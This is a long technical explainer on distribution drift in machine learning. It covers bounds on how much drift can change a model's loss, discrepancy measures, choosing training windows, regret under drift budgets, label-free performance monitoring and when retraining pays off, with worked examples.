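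Some fluctuations last longer than the period the data cover. A three-year temperature record, for example, may cover less than one full cycle of El Niño, the irregular warming of the Pacific that returns every few years. Nobody can tell from that record alone whether the difference between the first year and the last is a lasting change or part of a recurring pattern.

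## How much loss can a drift of a given size cause?

Total variation has the simplest connection to loss of any distance between distributions. If a model's loss always lies between 0 and 1, drift cannot change its expected loss by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Finer measures give tighter upper bounds on this change for a given class of models, and similar reasoning applies to learners that keep retraining as the distribution drifts.

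### The basic bound

Take a fixed model and write z for a pair of input and label, and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on that pair. The loss change between times t and u is

loss change = Σ_z ℓ(z) · (P_u(z) − P_t(z)).

Some pairs have become more common and others rarer. Each distribution sums to 1, so the total gain in probability equals the total fall, and both equal the total variation distance. The sum is largest if the model has loss 1 on every pair that became more common and loss 0 on every pair that became rarer. It then equals the total variation distance. In the opposite case it equals minus that distance. So for any model

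|loss change| ≤ TV(P_t, P_u),

where P_t and P_u are the joint distributions of inputs and labels.

Two earlier examples reach this limit, and they show that the size of a drift doesn't determine whether the loss rises or falls. The chip-card drift has a total variation distance of 0.8, and it raises the error rate of a model that always predicts "no chip" from 0.1 to 0.9. When the manufacturer improved product a, 2.5% of the joint probability moved, and the error rate of the model that predicts "no defect" fell by 2.5 percentage points.

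The limit applies only if the distance covers the label and every feature the model uses, taken together. Distances measured on single features or binned data can be smaller than this joint distance, so a model's loss can change by more than a limit calculated from them.

If the loss ranges from 0 to M, drift can raise the average loss by at most M times the total variation distance. If the loss has no maximum, there is no such limit. The faulty sensor described earlier, which adds 1,000 to one reading in a thousand, shifts the distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation. But if the true readings are near zero and a model always predicts zero, its mean squared error rises by about 1,000.

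Inequalities between distances give limits for other measures of drift. For a loss between 0 and 1, the loss change is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance and at most √(KL/2). The Wasserstein distance gives a limit only if the loss changes gradually with the data. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between data points, the loss change is at most K times the Wasserstein distance. A classifier's error rate does not meet this condition. If a model classifies every item that costs at least €10 as expensive, and a shop cuts all its €10 prices to €9.99, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01, but the model's predictions for all those items change.

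### Counting only what the models can register

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, start from a version of the basic bound that uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. They consider it uninformative in general, because the distance can be large even when a model trained on one distribution works well on the other. Their alternative is the discrepancy, which depends on the class of models. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, adapted it to drift in labelled data:

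disc(P_t, P_u) = max_h |E_u[L(Y, h(X))] − E_t[L(Y, h(X))]|,

where h runs over all models in the class. Every model obeys the basic bound, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the discrepancy is never larger than total variation. It can be far smaller.

Suppose a shop sells 100 items equally often, one at each whole-euro price from €1 to €100, and cuts every price by one cent. No price occurs in both periods, so the total variation distance is 1 and the basic bound allows any change in loss. Now suppose each rule in the class predicts whether a customer will return an item by checking whether its price is at least some threshold c, and each item's return rate stays the same. The price cut changes a rule's prediction for at most one of the 100 items, the one whose price crosses c. No rule's error rate can therefore change by more than 0.01, so the discrepancy is at most 0.01.

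Adding models to the class can raise the discrepancy but never lower it, because the discrepancy is a maximum over the class. Its value therefore depends on the class as well as the drift, and two teams with different classes can get different values from the same data. The discrepancy is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is not always a metric, because it can be zero for two different distributions if no model in the class distinguishes them.

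The retraining gain is also at most twice the discrepancy. Suppose f is the best model in the class before the drift and g is the best one after it. Before the drift, f is at least as good as g. The drift then raises the loss of f by at most the discrepancy and lowers the loss of g by at most the same amount, so g ends up ahead by at most twice the discrepancy. For example, if the share of chip cards moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the two constant models start with equal error rates of 0.5 and end at 0.6 and 0.4. The retraining gain is 0.2, twice the discrepancy of 0.1.

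Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) explain in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* that, for binary labels, the discrepancy between two samples can be computed by training a model. The method combines equal numbers of old and new points, flips the labels of the new ones, and finds the model with the lowest error rate e on the combined set. Measured against the true labels, this model's error rate on the new points exceeds its error rate on the old points by as much as possible. The discrepancy is 1 − 2e, provided that the model class contains the opposite of each of its models. If the best model gets 40% of the combined set wrong, the discrepancy is 0.2.

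In a small sample, a flexible class of models will contain one with an error rate below 50% by chance, so the estimate is too high when there is no drift. The same happens with total variation, but here the size of the overestimate depends on how well the class can fit random labels, not on the number of possible inputs. Mansour and colleagues prove that, for classes of limited richness, the estimation error shrinks roughly like √(log m / m) as the sample size m grows, even for continuous data.

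### Discrepancy without labels

The original definition by Mansour and colleagues needs no labels. The true labelling rule is unknown and could match any model in the class, so they compare models with each other. For the error rate, their discrepancy is the largest change in how often any two models in the class disagree. Inputs alone are enough to estimate it, but a bound on the loss then needs an additional term. With losses that satisfy the triangle inequality, such as the error rate, the new loss of a model h is at most the sum of

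- the loss of the best new model on the new data,
- the disagreement between h and the best old model on the old inputs,
- the discrepancy between the old and new inputs,
- the disagreement between the best old and best new models on the old inputs.

Posterior drift enters through the last term. When the apartment hunter buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the news stays the same, so the discrepancy between the inputs is zero. But the best old and new filters disagree about most articles on houses. Measuring this term requires labelled data, so a small discrepancy between inputs guarantees a small change in loss only with an added assumption about the labels.

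Bounds of this type can also be loose. Mansour and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier one by Ben-David and colleagues in the extreme case where the class contains only one model. If that model has an error rate of 10% in both periods, their bound gives 10% and the earlier one gives 30%.

### How far back should a learner train?

A learner that retrains on the last r points has to balance two errors. Suppose it picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on those points. Its excess error is that model's error rate on the current distribution minus the error rate of the best model in the class.

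Statistical error arises because a poor model can look good by luck when there are few points. The risk grows with the richness of the class, usually measured by its VC dimension ν, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible combination. For example, the rules "price at least c" and "price below c" can produce all four combinations of labels for two different prices. With three prices, no rule can give the cheapest and most expensive items one label and the middle item the other, so ν = 2. Linear classifiers with nine features have ν = 10. The statistical error is of order √(ν/r).

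Drift error arises because older points come from other distributions. If the discrepancy between successive distributions is at most Δ, a point from k steps ago comes from a distribution at most kΔ away from the present one. The average over the window is then about rΔ/2. This amount counts twice, because drift can make the chosen model look better than it now is and the best model look worse. With the constants set to one, the bound on the excess error is

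bound(r) = √(ν/r) + rΔ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ½ · √ν · r^(−3/2) = Δ, so the best window and its bound are

r = (ν/(4Δ²))^(1/3) and bound = 3 · (νΔ/4)^(1/3) ≈ 1.9 · (νΔ)^(1/3).

For ν = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window has about 2,900 points:

| Points in the window | Statistical error | Drift error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.183 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
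| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 30,000 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.318 |

If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 730 points and the bound doubles to 0.175. The bound grows with the cube root of the drift's speed, so slow drift raises it more than one might expect. The drift would have to slow to an eighth of its speed to halve the bound. Mohri and Muñoz Medina stress that such a bound does not converge to zero as the learner collects more data. A window that is ten times too long is worse than one that is ten times too short, because shortening the window by some factor raises the statistical error only by the square root of that factor.

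Bartlett introduced the limit on the change per step in 1992, using the L1 distance. Long showed in 1998 that an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3) is achievable, and Barve and Long proved that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Mohri and Muñoz Medina obtained the same rate with Δ measured by discrepancy. When the loss is an error rate, discrepancy is never larger than the L1 distance, so their guarantee is at least as strong in this respect.

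The classical results don't establish whether a computer can find the best model in reasonable time. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives an efficient method for learning linear classifiers when some training labels are wrong. Its excess error is of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, where the margin γ describes how clearly the classifier separates the two classes. The exponent is still one third, but a narrower margin increases the excess error for the same drift. If every label has the same probability of being wrong, the excess is relative to the best error rate possible at that moment, up to logarithmic factors. With Massart noise, where this probability varies between inputs but is at most η, getting well below an error rate of η is computationally hard even without drift.

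### Distance from the present or length of the path?

The term rΔ assumes the worst case, in which every step leads further away from the present distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal set out a chain of quantities that all limit the drift error of a window:

distance between the present and the window's average distribution
≤ average distance from the present
≤ largest distance from the present
≤ path length.

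The next table compares the last three for four versions of the chip-card stream, each seen from the end of a 100-week window. The models are the two constant ones, so the discrepancy equals total variation.

| The past 100 weeks | Average distance from the present | Largest distance from the present | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb to 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Jump from 0.1 to 0.9, 10 weeks ago | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
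| Jump from 0.1 to 0.9, 90 weeks ago | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Alternation between 0.1 and 0.108 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.79 |

The four streams have nearly the same path length, but they differ in how much danger they pose to a learner. After the recent jump, 90% of the learner's training data are out of date, compared with 10% after the older jump. In the alternating stream, old data are almost as good as new. The average distance from the present is therefore the most informative of the three measures for a learner that trains on a window. Even this measure can overstate the danger. If the share of chip cards is now 0.5 and was 0.4 in half of the window and 0.6 in the other half, the average distance is 0.1, but the share over the whole window is 0.5, the same as now.

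Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the choice of measure changes the guarantee. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels flip back and forth in two tiny intervals, so the distribution moves by Δ at every step but no past distribution is more than Δ away from the present one. A method that knows only the step size uses about Δ^(−2/3) points and guarantees an error of order Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.001, that is 100 points and an error of 0.1. With a million points and all constants set to one, a guarantee based on the largest distance from the present gives an error of about 0.004.

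Random movement falls between these extremes. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) analyses a learner whose ideal parameters follow a random walk, and whose window gives it the average of those parameters over the last W tasks. The expected squared distance between this average and the current ideal parameters grows in proportion to W. If the parameters moved steadily in one direction, the squared distance would grow in proportion to W².

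The difference is large even for one parameter that moves by 0.01 per step. With W = 100, the squared lag is about 0.003 if each step goes up or down at random and about 0.25 if all steps go the same way. If each observation also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best window has about 173 observations in the first case and 27 in the second. The two streams have the same path length, so a learner could not choose the best window from path length alone.

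### Choosing a window without measuring the drift

The formula for the best window requires Δ, which is usually unknown. Estimating the distance from the present directly is hopeless if each distribution supplies only one point. Mazzetto and Upfal solve this problem with an algorithm that compares windows with each other:

1. Start with the most recent point, so r = 1.
2. Compute the discrepancy between the last r points and the last 2r points.
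3. If it is at most four times the statistical error expected for r points, double r and return to step 2.
4. If it is larger, or if there are too few points left to double r, train on the last r points.

Doubling the window reduces the expected statistical error by a known factor of √2. By the triangle inequality, it can increase the drift error by at most the discrepancy between the two windows' underlying distributions. The algorithm can therefore test whether more data would help without knowing how far either window's distribution is from the current one. If the discrepancy in step 2 is too large to be due to chance, some distribution within the last 2r steps must be far from the current one.

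With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the smallest value, over all r, of √(ν/r) plus the largest distance from the present, apart from a small extra term that also shrinks as r grows. On a stream without drift, the window keeps growing and the error tends to zero, whereas a method with a fixed Δ would stop at the same window length however stable the data were. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a matching lower bound. For any learner and any prescribed growth of the largest distance with r, there is a stream on which the learner's excess error is of this order with probability at least 1/8.

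The proof multiplies the statistical error by 21, so with ν = 10 and the other constants set to one, this term alone falls below 0.1 only with more than 440,000 points. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about how error scales with drift but gives little idea of the error on a stream of ordinary length. The algorithm must also compute the discrepancy in step 2, which is hard to do exactly for many classes. An approximation that is too low by up to a factor α can weaken the guarantee by a factor of order α².

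The same trade-off applies to estimating the distribution itself. For k categories and an error measured in total variation, the bound is of order √(k/r) plus the largest distance from the present distribution. The earlier algorithm requires k as an input and assumes a fixed set of categories, but an online shop, for instance, keeps adding and dropping products. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, replaces √k with the sum of the square roots of the observed shares, which the new algorithm computes from the data.

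This can make a large difference. Suppose ten products each account for 9.9% of sales, and 990 others share the remaining 1% equally. The sum of the square roots is about 6.3, compared with √1000 ≈ 31.6, so the limit on the statistical error is about a fifth as large for the same window. The algorithm can then stop at a shorter window and tolerate faster drift.

### Regret under a variation budget

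The window bounds concern the error at one moment, whereas Besbes and colleagues add up the losses over a whole stream. They define regret as a decision maker's total loss over T steps minus the total loss from choosing the best action at every step. This benchmark is demanding because the best action can change. In one of their examples, the loss of action x is x² in the first half of the stream and x² − 2x in the second, so the best action moves from 0 to 1. The best single action for the whole stream is ½, and its total loss is T/4 higher than that of switching from 0 to 1 at the halfway point.

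The lowest regret that a method can guarantee for a given variation budget V depends on the shape of the cost functions and on what the decision maker observes. Convex functions are bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts, while strongly convex ones curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. A noisy gradient is an inexact reading of the slope at the chosen action. The last column gives the regret per step for T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, with constants set to one.

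| Cost functions and feedback | Regret without drift | Regret with budget V | Average regret per step, T = 1,000,000 and V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, noisy gradient | √T | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 0.022 |
| Strongly convex, noisy gradient | log T | √(VT) | 0.003 |
| Strongly convex, noisy cost | √T | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 0.022 |

In the first and third rows, the average regret per step is (V/T)^(1/3). Since V/T is the average change per step, this is the same cube root as in (νΔ)^(1/3). Suitable methods make the average regret tend to zero if the budget grows more slowly than T, but no method can if the budget grows in proportion to T. Even a fixed budget raises the order of the total regret, from √T to T^(2/3) in the first row.

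The method behind these upper bounds is simple. It restarts an ordinary learning algorithm every b steps and forgets most of what came before. Besbes and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

⌈T/b⌉ · G(b) + 2bV,

where G(b) is the algorithm's regret against the best single action within b steps. Short batches increase the first term because the algorithm keeps starting again, and long ones increase the second because no single action stays good. With G(b) = √b and the numbers in the table, the best batch has about 855 steps.

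The budget counts a change in full even if it affects only a single action. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) proposes a family of budgets that give less weight to a change that is brief or affects only a small part of the possible actions. The resulting regret bounds depend on the action's dimension, which does not appear in the exponents of the original rates.

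### Budgets for losses and budgets for data

The budget of Besbes and colleagues measures changes in the cost functions, not in the data. It also counts changes that make every action worse by the same amount, although these leave the best action unchanged and cause no regret. Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift*, compare two alternatives. They study flow matching, a way of generating data such as images, in which a neural network learns the velocities that carry random noise to realistic examples.

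Their loss-based budget, Ω, sums the changes in the differences between models' losses, so a change shared by all models cancels out. Their data-based budget, V_μ, sums the Wasserstein-2 distances between successive data distributions. They state that no equivalence between the two holds for all classes of models, in either direction.

The budgets can differ widely. For example, the data might alternate between two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, while the models can learn only a constant velocity. When the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, every model's squared error rises by 3, so their ranking stays the same. Each alternation therefore adds 0 to Ω, 1 to V_μ and 3 to a budget for the largest change in any model's loss. After 1,000 alternations, the totals are 0, 1,000 and 3,000. A monitor of the data would report constant, substantial drift even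 though the best model in this class stays the same.

If the method mixes enough random noise into the data, Ω is at most a constant times V_μ, plus small remainders. The constant depends on the model class, including how large the models' outputs can be. A small movement of the data then guarantees a small change in relative losses, but a small change in relative losses doesn't imply that the data moved only a little.

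Srikanth and Aggarwal prove that the best possible regret is of order √(TΩ) for the first budget and T^(1/3) · V_μ^(2/3) for the second, apart from logarithmic factors and the regret added by imperfect models and training. The rates differ because squared error is flat near its minimum, so if the ideal prediction moves by a small amount ε, the old prediction has an excess squared error of only ε². With a million steps and V_μ = 10, the second rate gives a total regret of about 460. Converting V_μ into a limit on Ω and using the first rate would give about 3,200. The data-based budget can therefore give a stronger guarantee, even though it also counts movements irrelevant to the models.

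### When the learner causes the drift

All the bounds so far assume that the stream moves regardless of what the learner does. But a recommender system changes its users' tastes by what it shows them, and then learns from their responses. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, divides the movement at each step into the distance the distribution would have moved if the learner had taken no action and the additional movement caused by the action. The drift budget C is the sum of both parts over the stream.

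Zaichyk measures the movement in Fisher-Rao distance, the length of the shortest route between two distributions through the family of possible distributions. For a yes-or-no variable, this route is the arc described earlier for the Hellinger distance, on a scale about 2.8 times as large. The chip drift from 0.1 to 0.9 has a Fisher-Rao length of 1.85. Under regularity conditions, a model's loss changes by at most this length times the largest standard deviation of its loss along the route. For an error rate, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the limit for the chip drift is 0.93, slightly above the true maximum of 0.8.

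The quantity that Zaichyk bounds is not regret. It is the gap between the average loss recorded on the stream and the average loss that the same models would have on the next step's distribution. In other words, it measures how well past performance predicts performance one step ahead. The expected gap is at most of order

1/√T + C/T,

plus a remainder that is small if the learner's actions are small. The first term is sampling error, and the second is the average movement per step. Zaichyk proves that this rate is the best possible for streams of this kind. Path length is the natural measure here, because the question concerns successive distributions and not the distance between old training data and the present. Even back-and-forth movement counts, since each step can change the loss of the model then in use.

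Suppose users' tastes move by 0.001 per step on their own and by another 0.004 because of the recommendations. If the loss is an error rate, the drift can then contribute at most about 0.0025 to the gap, however long the stream is. If the recommendations stopped influencing tastes, this limit would fall to 0.0005. Separating the two parts is useful because the learner controls only the second, but measuring them separately requires knowing how the distribution would have moved without the learner's actions, which ordinary records of the stream do not show.

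The drift may not be detectable from the recorded losses either. Zaichyk constructs streams in which the distribution repeatedly takes a small step of size δ in one of two directions and then returns. The effect on the next step's loss is proportional to δ, but the statistical evidence for the direction of the step is proportional to δ². Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the total evidence while leaving the path length and the total effect on the loss unchanged. As a result, two streams can differ by order C/T in their losses one step ahead even though no analysis of the recorded data can reliably tell them apart.

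## When does drift leave a model's loss unchanged?

The total variation distance limits how far drift can move a model's loss, but drifts of the same size can raise the loss, lower it or leave it as it was. A stream with only two inputs, a and b, is enough to show this. At first both are equally common, and label 1 has a probability of 0.2 on a and 0.8 on b. The model predicts 0 on a and 1 on b. Its error rate is 0.2, and no other rule does better. Now consider four drifts:

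1. Input a becomes more common and makes up 70% of the data.
2. The probability of label 1 on a rises from 0.2 to 0.6.
3. The probabilities of label 1 become 0 on a and 1 on b.
4. The probabilities of label 1 become 0.4 on a and 0.6 on b.

In each case the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions is 0.2.

| | Distance between inputs | Distance between label frequencies | Error of the old model | Lowest possible error | Retraining gain |
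|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Drift 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Drift 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Drift 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Drift 1 doesn't change the model's error rate because the model has the same error rate on both inputs. If it had erred on 10% of a and 30% of b, the same drift would have lowered its error rate from 0.2 to 0.16. After drift 2, a rule that predicts 1 on both inputs has a lower error rate than the old model. Drift 3 makes the labels fully predictable. Drift 4 makes them harder to predict, and no new rule can correct for this.

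A model's error rate is the total probability of the input-label pairs it gets wrong. Drift leaves the error rate unchanged exactly when as much probability moves into this group of pairs as moves out of it. Probability can move freely among the pairs the model gets wrong, and among those it gets right, without affecting the error rate. A drift can therefore have a total variation distance of 1 and leave the error rate unchanged, for example if a shop replaces its whole stock and the model errs on the same share of the new items.

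The discrepancy does not separate the harmful drifts from the harmless ones either. It is 0.12 for drift 1 and 0.2 for each of the other drifts when computed over the four possible rules for two inputs.

### What the inputs cannot show

Only drift 1 changes P(X), so a monitor that tracks the inputs would detect the one drift that leaves the loss unchanged and miss the three that change it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme case: all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" while the pictures stay the same. A perfect classifier's error rate would rise from 0 to 100%. Tracking the model's predictions would also miss this change, since a fixed model gives the same predictions on the same inputs.

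Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an analyst who knows the old joint distribution and the new input distribution exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if some assumption about the drift singles out one possible P(Y|X). Two common assumptions do this. The first is that P(Y|X) has not changed and no new inputs have appeared. The second is that P(X|Y) has not changed, so only the label frequencies have changed.

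The two assumptions can imply different error rates for the same inputs. Suppose again that a rises to 70% of the data, but that the model always predicts 0. The inputs are equally consistent with both assumptions, but the model's error rate is now 0.38 if P(Y|X) is constant and 0.17 if P(X|Y) is constant.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a way to estimate accuracy without new labels. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled points below it equals the model's error rate on those points. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new points below the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, this estimate was two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For drifts 2 to 4, the method would still estimate an error rate of 0.2, because neither the inputs nor the model's confidence has changed.

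Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present a monitor called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It generates many variants of the model's predictions and raises an alarm if, on new inputs, one of them disagrees with the model more than variants normally do. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, but their proof also relies on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

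Even when the inputs do change, the change alone may not be enough to identify the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If its users' recorded activity falls, they may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a faulty join between two database tables may have replaced their activity with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

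The team simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, in two ways that need no new labels. Importance weighting gives old records more weight if they resemble the new inputs, which assumes that P(Y|X) is constant. Optimal transport pairs each new input with an old record and gives it that record's label, which assumes that the recorded features changed but the people did not. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

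| Cause | Assuming no change in the score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes, but for the other cause or a mixture of the two, it does worse than assuming that the score did not change. The failed join also shows that posterior drift can arise without any change in people's behaviour. Many users with a recorded activity of zero are actually active, so the probability of leaving given the recorded activity is different.

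### When is the old model no longer the best?

With labels, an analyst can see all four drifts but still has to decide which changes matter to the model. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) compares three definitions of such a change. Each involves two windows and some margin C greater than zero.

- No common good model: every model in the class has a loss more than C above the lowest achievable loss in at least one of the windows.
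- Changed training result: on the second window, a model trained on enough data from the first has a loss more than C higher than one trained on enough data from the second, with high probability.
- Changed loss: a model that is best or nearly best in the first window has a loss more than C higher in the second.

Drift 2 meets all three definitions, and drift 4 meets only the third. Drifts 1 and 3 meet none, since the third counts only a rise in loss.

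The first two definitions are closely related if the training method is consistent, meaning that with enough data its loss gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable. If no model is good in both windows, the training result must change. The converse can fail when several models tie for best, as in this corrected version of an example in the paper. The old data contain the input 1 with label 0 and the input 2 with label 1. The class has two rules, one that predicts 1 if the input is at least 2 and one that predicts 1 only if it is exactly 2, and both fit the old data perfectly. Then the input 3 appears, with label 1, and makes up a third of the data. The first rule is still perfect, but the second is now wrong on a third of the data, so whether retraining helps depends on which rule the learner originally picked.

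When only one model minimizes the loss, such ties cannot occur and the first two definitions are equivalent. Any two consistent training methods for the same class are then affected by drift between the same windows. This need not hold for inconsistent methods. For example, if a method ignores the data and always returns the same model, its training result never changes, however much the distribution does.

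### When a rising error means that retraining will help

The third definition is the one that stream learners use in practice, because the prequential error is cheap to compute and many detectors watch it for a rise. Its relation to the other two follows from a short identity. If a model was the best in its class before the drift, then

loss change = retraining gain + change in the lowest achievable loss.

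For drift 2 this is 0.2 = 0.1 + 0.1, for drift 3 it is −0.2 = 0 − 0.2, and for drift 4 it is 0.2 = 0 + 0.2. If the lowest achievable loss is constant, the last term is zero and the loss rises exactly when retraining would help. Hinder and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for any consistent training method, which gives a mathematical justification for retraining when the error rises.

If the lowest achievable loss rises, there can be false alarms. Drift 4 doubles the error rate, and a learner that responds by discarding its old data and starting afresh gains nothing. If the lowest achievable loss falls, the error can hide a real opportunity. In another of the paper's examples, the models are rules of the form "predict 1 if x is above some threshold". The old data consist of four equally common pairs:

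| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | x = −1, label 0 | x = 0, label 0 | x = 0, label 1 | x = 1, label 1 |
| New data | x = −1, label 0 | x = 0, label 0 | x = ½, label 1 | x = 1, label 1 |

On the old data, a threshold of −½ gets only the second pair wrong. Its error rate of 25% is the lowest possible, because the two pairs at x = 0 have different labels. On the new data it still gets only the second pair wrong, so its error rate is unchanged. (The paper prints this rate as 1/2, but the pairs it lists give 1/4.) A threshold of ¼ now makes no errors. The retraining gain is therefore 25 percentage points, but a detector that monitors the error rate would not raise an alarm.

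The condition is therefore hard to meet, and the prequential error cannot show whether a stream meets it. Finding out whether the lowest achievable loss has changed requires training a new model on the new data, which would reveal the retraining gain directly. The theorem also concerns a model trained once on the first window, whereas the prequential error usually comes from a learner that keeps updating.

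Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that a detector that monitors the error rate can fail to distinguish corrupted inputs from real drift. Retraining on the corrupted data may lower the error while the fault lasts, but the new model will have learned the fault and will be wrong once an engineer repairs the data.

Drifts 3 and 4 leave the best model unchanged only because the loss is the error rate, which doesn't depend on how confident a prediction is. Suppose instead that the model outputs the probability of label 1, and its loss is the squared difference between this probability and the label. The best model at the start then outputs 0.2 on a and 0.8 on b.

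| | Squared loss of the old model | Lowest possible squared loss | Retraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Drift 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Drift 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Drift 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Drift 4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The retraining gain is now the average squared change in the label probability over the new inputs, so it is positive for every posterior drift. Hinder and colleagues prove more generally that, with squared loss and a model class flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, there is posterior drift if and only if some pair of windows has no good model in common. A bank that sets interest rates by the probability of default could not safely ignore a drift like the fourth, though a bank that only accepts or rejects applicants might.

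### Covariate drift in linear models and decision trees

In that theorem, covariate drift alone never changes the best model, because a flexible model can fit every region of the input space at once. A less flexible model may have to fit one region poorly in order to fit another well. Hinder and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The label is positive if the coordinates have the same sign and negative otherwise, and this rule never changes. All points come from the left half of the square, where x₁ is negative, in the first window and from the right half in the second.

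On the left half, the label is positive exactly when x₂ is negative, so a horizontal line separates the classes perfectly. The same line separates them on the right half, but the labels are reversed. A linear model that was perfect in the first window is therefore wrong about every point in the second. No straight line separates the classes on the whole square, so old data from the left half can only hinder learning on the right half, and the learner has to discard them.

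A decision tree can first split on the sign of x₁ and then use a different rule on each side. Hinder and colleagues conclude that covariate drift never makes it necessary to remove old data from the training window of a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour model, but may do so for a linear regression or a linear support vector machine.

This result guarantees that a good tree for both halves exists, so the learner can add the new data to the old. But the learner still needs the new data, because trees are not immune to covariate drift. A tree trained only on the left half gains nothing from splitting on x₁, so it would learn the same rule as the linear model and fail just as completely on the right half.

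Their experiment shows both effects. It used eight artificial datasets and three real ones (electricity prices, forest cover and Nebraska weather), all with two labels. They shuffled the real data to remove unknown drift. They created posterior drift by switching labels, and covariate drift by dividing the input space with a random decision tree. This gave each dataset two input distributions and two labelling rules, in all four combinations. They trained eight kinds of model on one combination, tested them on another, and repeated this 1,000 times.

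Both kinds of drift significantly reduced accuracy for every model, including decision trees, on every dataset, except that the result was inconclusive for two linear models on one artificial dataset under covariate drift. Training on the old and new windows together mostly brought accuracy after covariate drift to a level statistically indistinguishable from accuracy without drift, but accuracy stayed lower after posterior drift. After covariate drift, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models benefited most from the combined data, forests and other tree ensembles benefited moderately, and the linear models and naive Bayes did not benefit.

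These findings support the distinction between flexible and inflexible models, but they are a weak test of the prequential error. Switching labels changes the right answer but doesn't necessarily make it harder to predict, so the lowest achievable error probably stayed about the same under posterior drift. The experiment did not include streams that become noisier, like drift 4, where a rising error is misleading.

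### What should the loss be compared with?

Whether a drift counts as harmful depends on what the model's loss is compared with. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if the loss rises too far above the same model's loss under the original conditions. By this standard, drifts 2 and 4 are equally harmful. This is the right comparison for a hospital that wants to know if its doctors can still rely on a model's predictions, but it does not show whether a better model is available.

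Deciding whether to retrain requires comparing the old model's loss with a new model's. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the benefit of replacing an old model against the cost. Sadeghian and colleagues express this cost in prediction errors, so it can be compared directly with the number of errors that retraining prevents. If the model will make 5,000 predictions before the next opportunity to update it, retraining after drift 2 prevents 500 errors, so it is worthwhile if its cost is equivalent to fewer than 500 errors. Retraining after drift 4 prevents no errors, so it is not worthwhile at any cost.

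The best possible model is unknown in practice, so researchers use one trained on recent data in its place. If labels are scarce, this new model may perform much worse than the best one, and may even be worse than the old one. The measured gain from retraining is then too small or negative, although the true gain is never below zero.

In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) measured both quantities on English texts. They divided each dataset into periods, trained a separate model on each and tested it on all later periods. The next table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text. The last column is the retrained model's score minus the old model's first score. Both models were one period old when tested, so the difference roughly indicates whether the task became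 easier or harder.

| Task | Old model, first test | Old model, last period | Retrained model, last period | Measured gain from retraining | Change between fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 2.2 | +12.5 |
| Restoring capital letters, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 1.2 | −1.9 |
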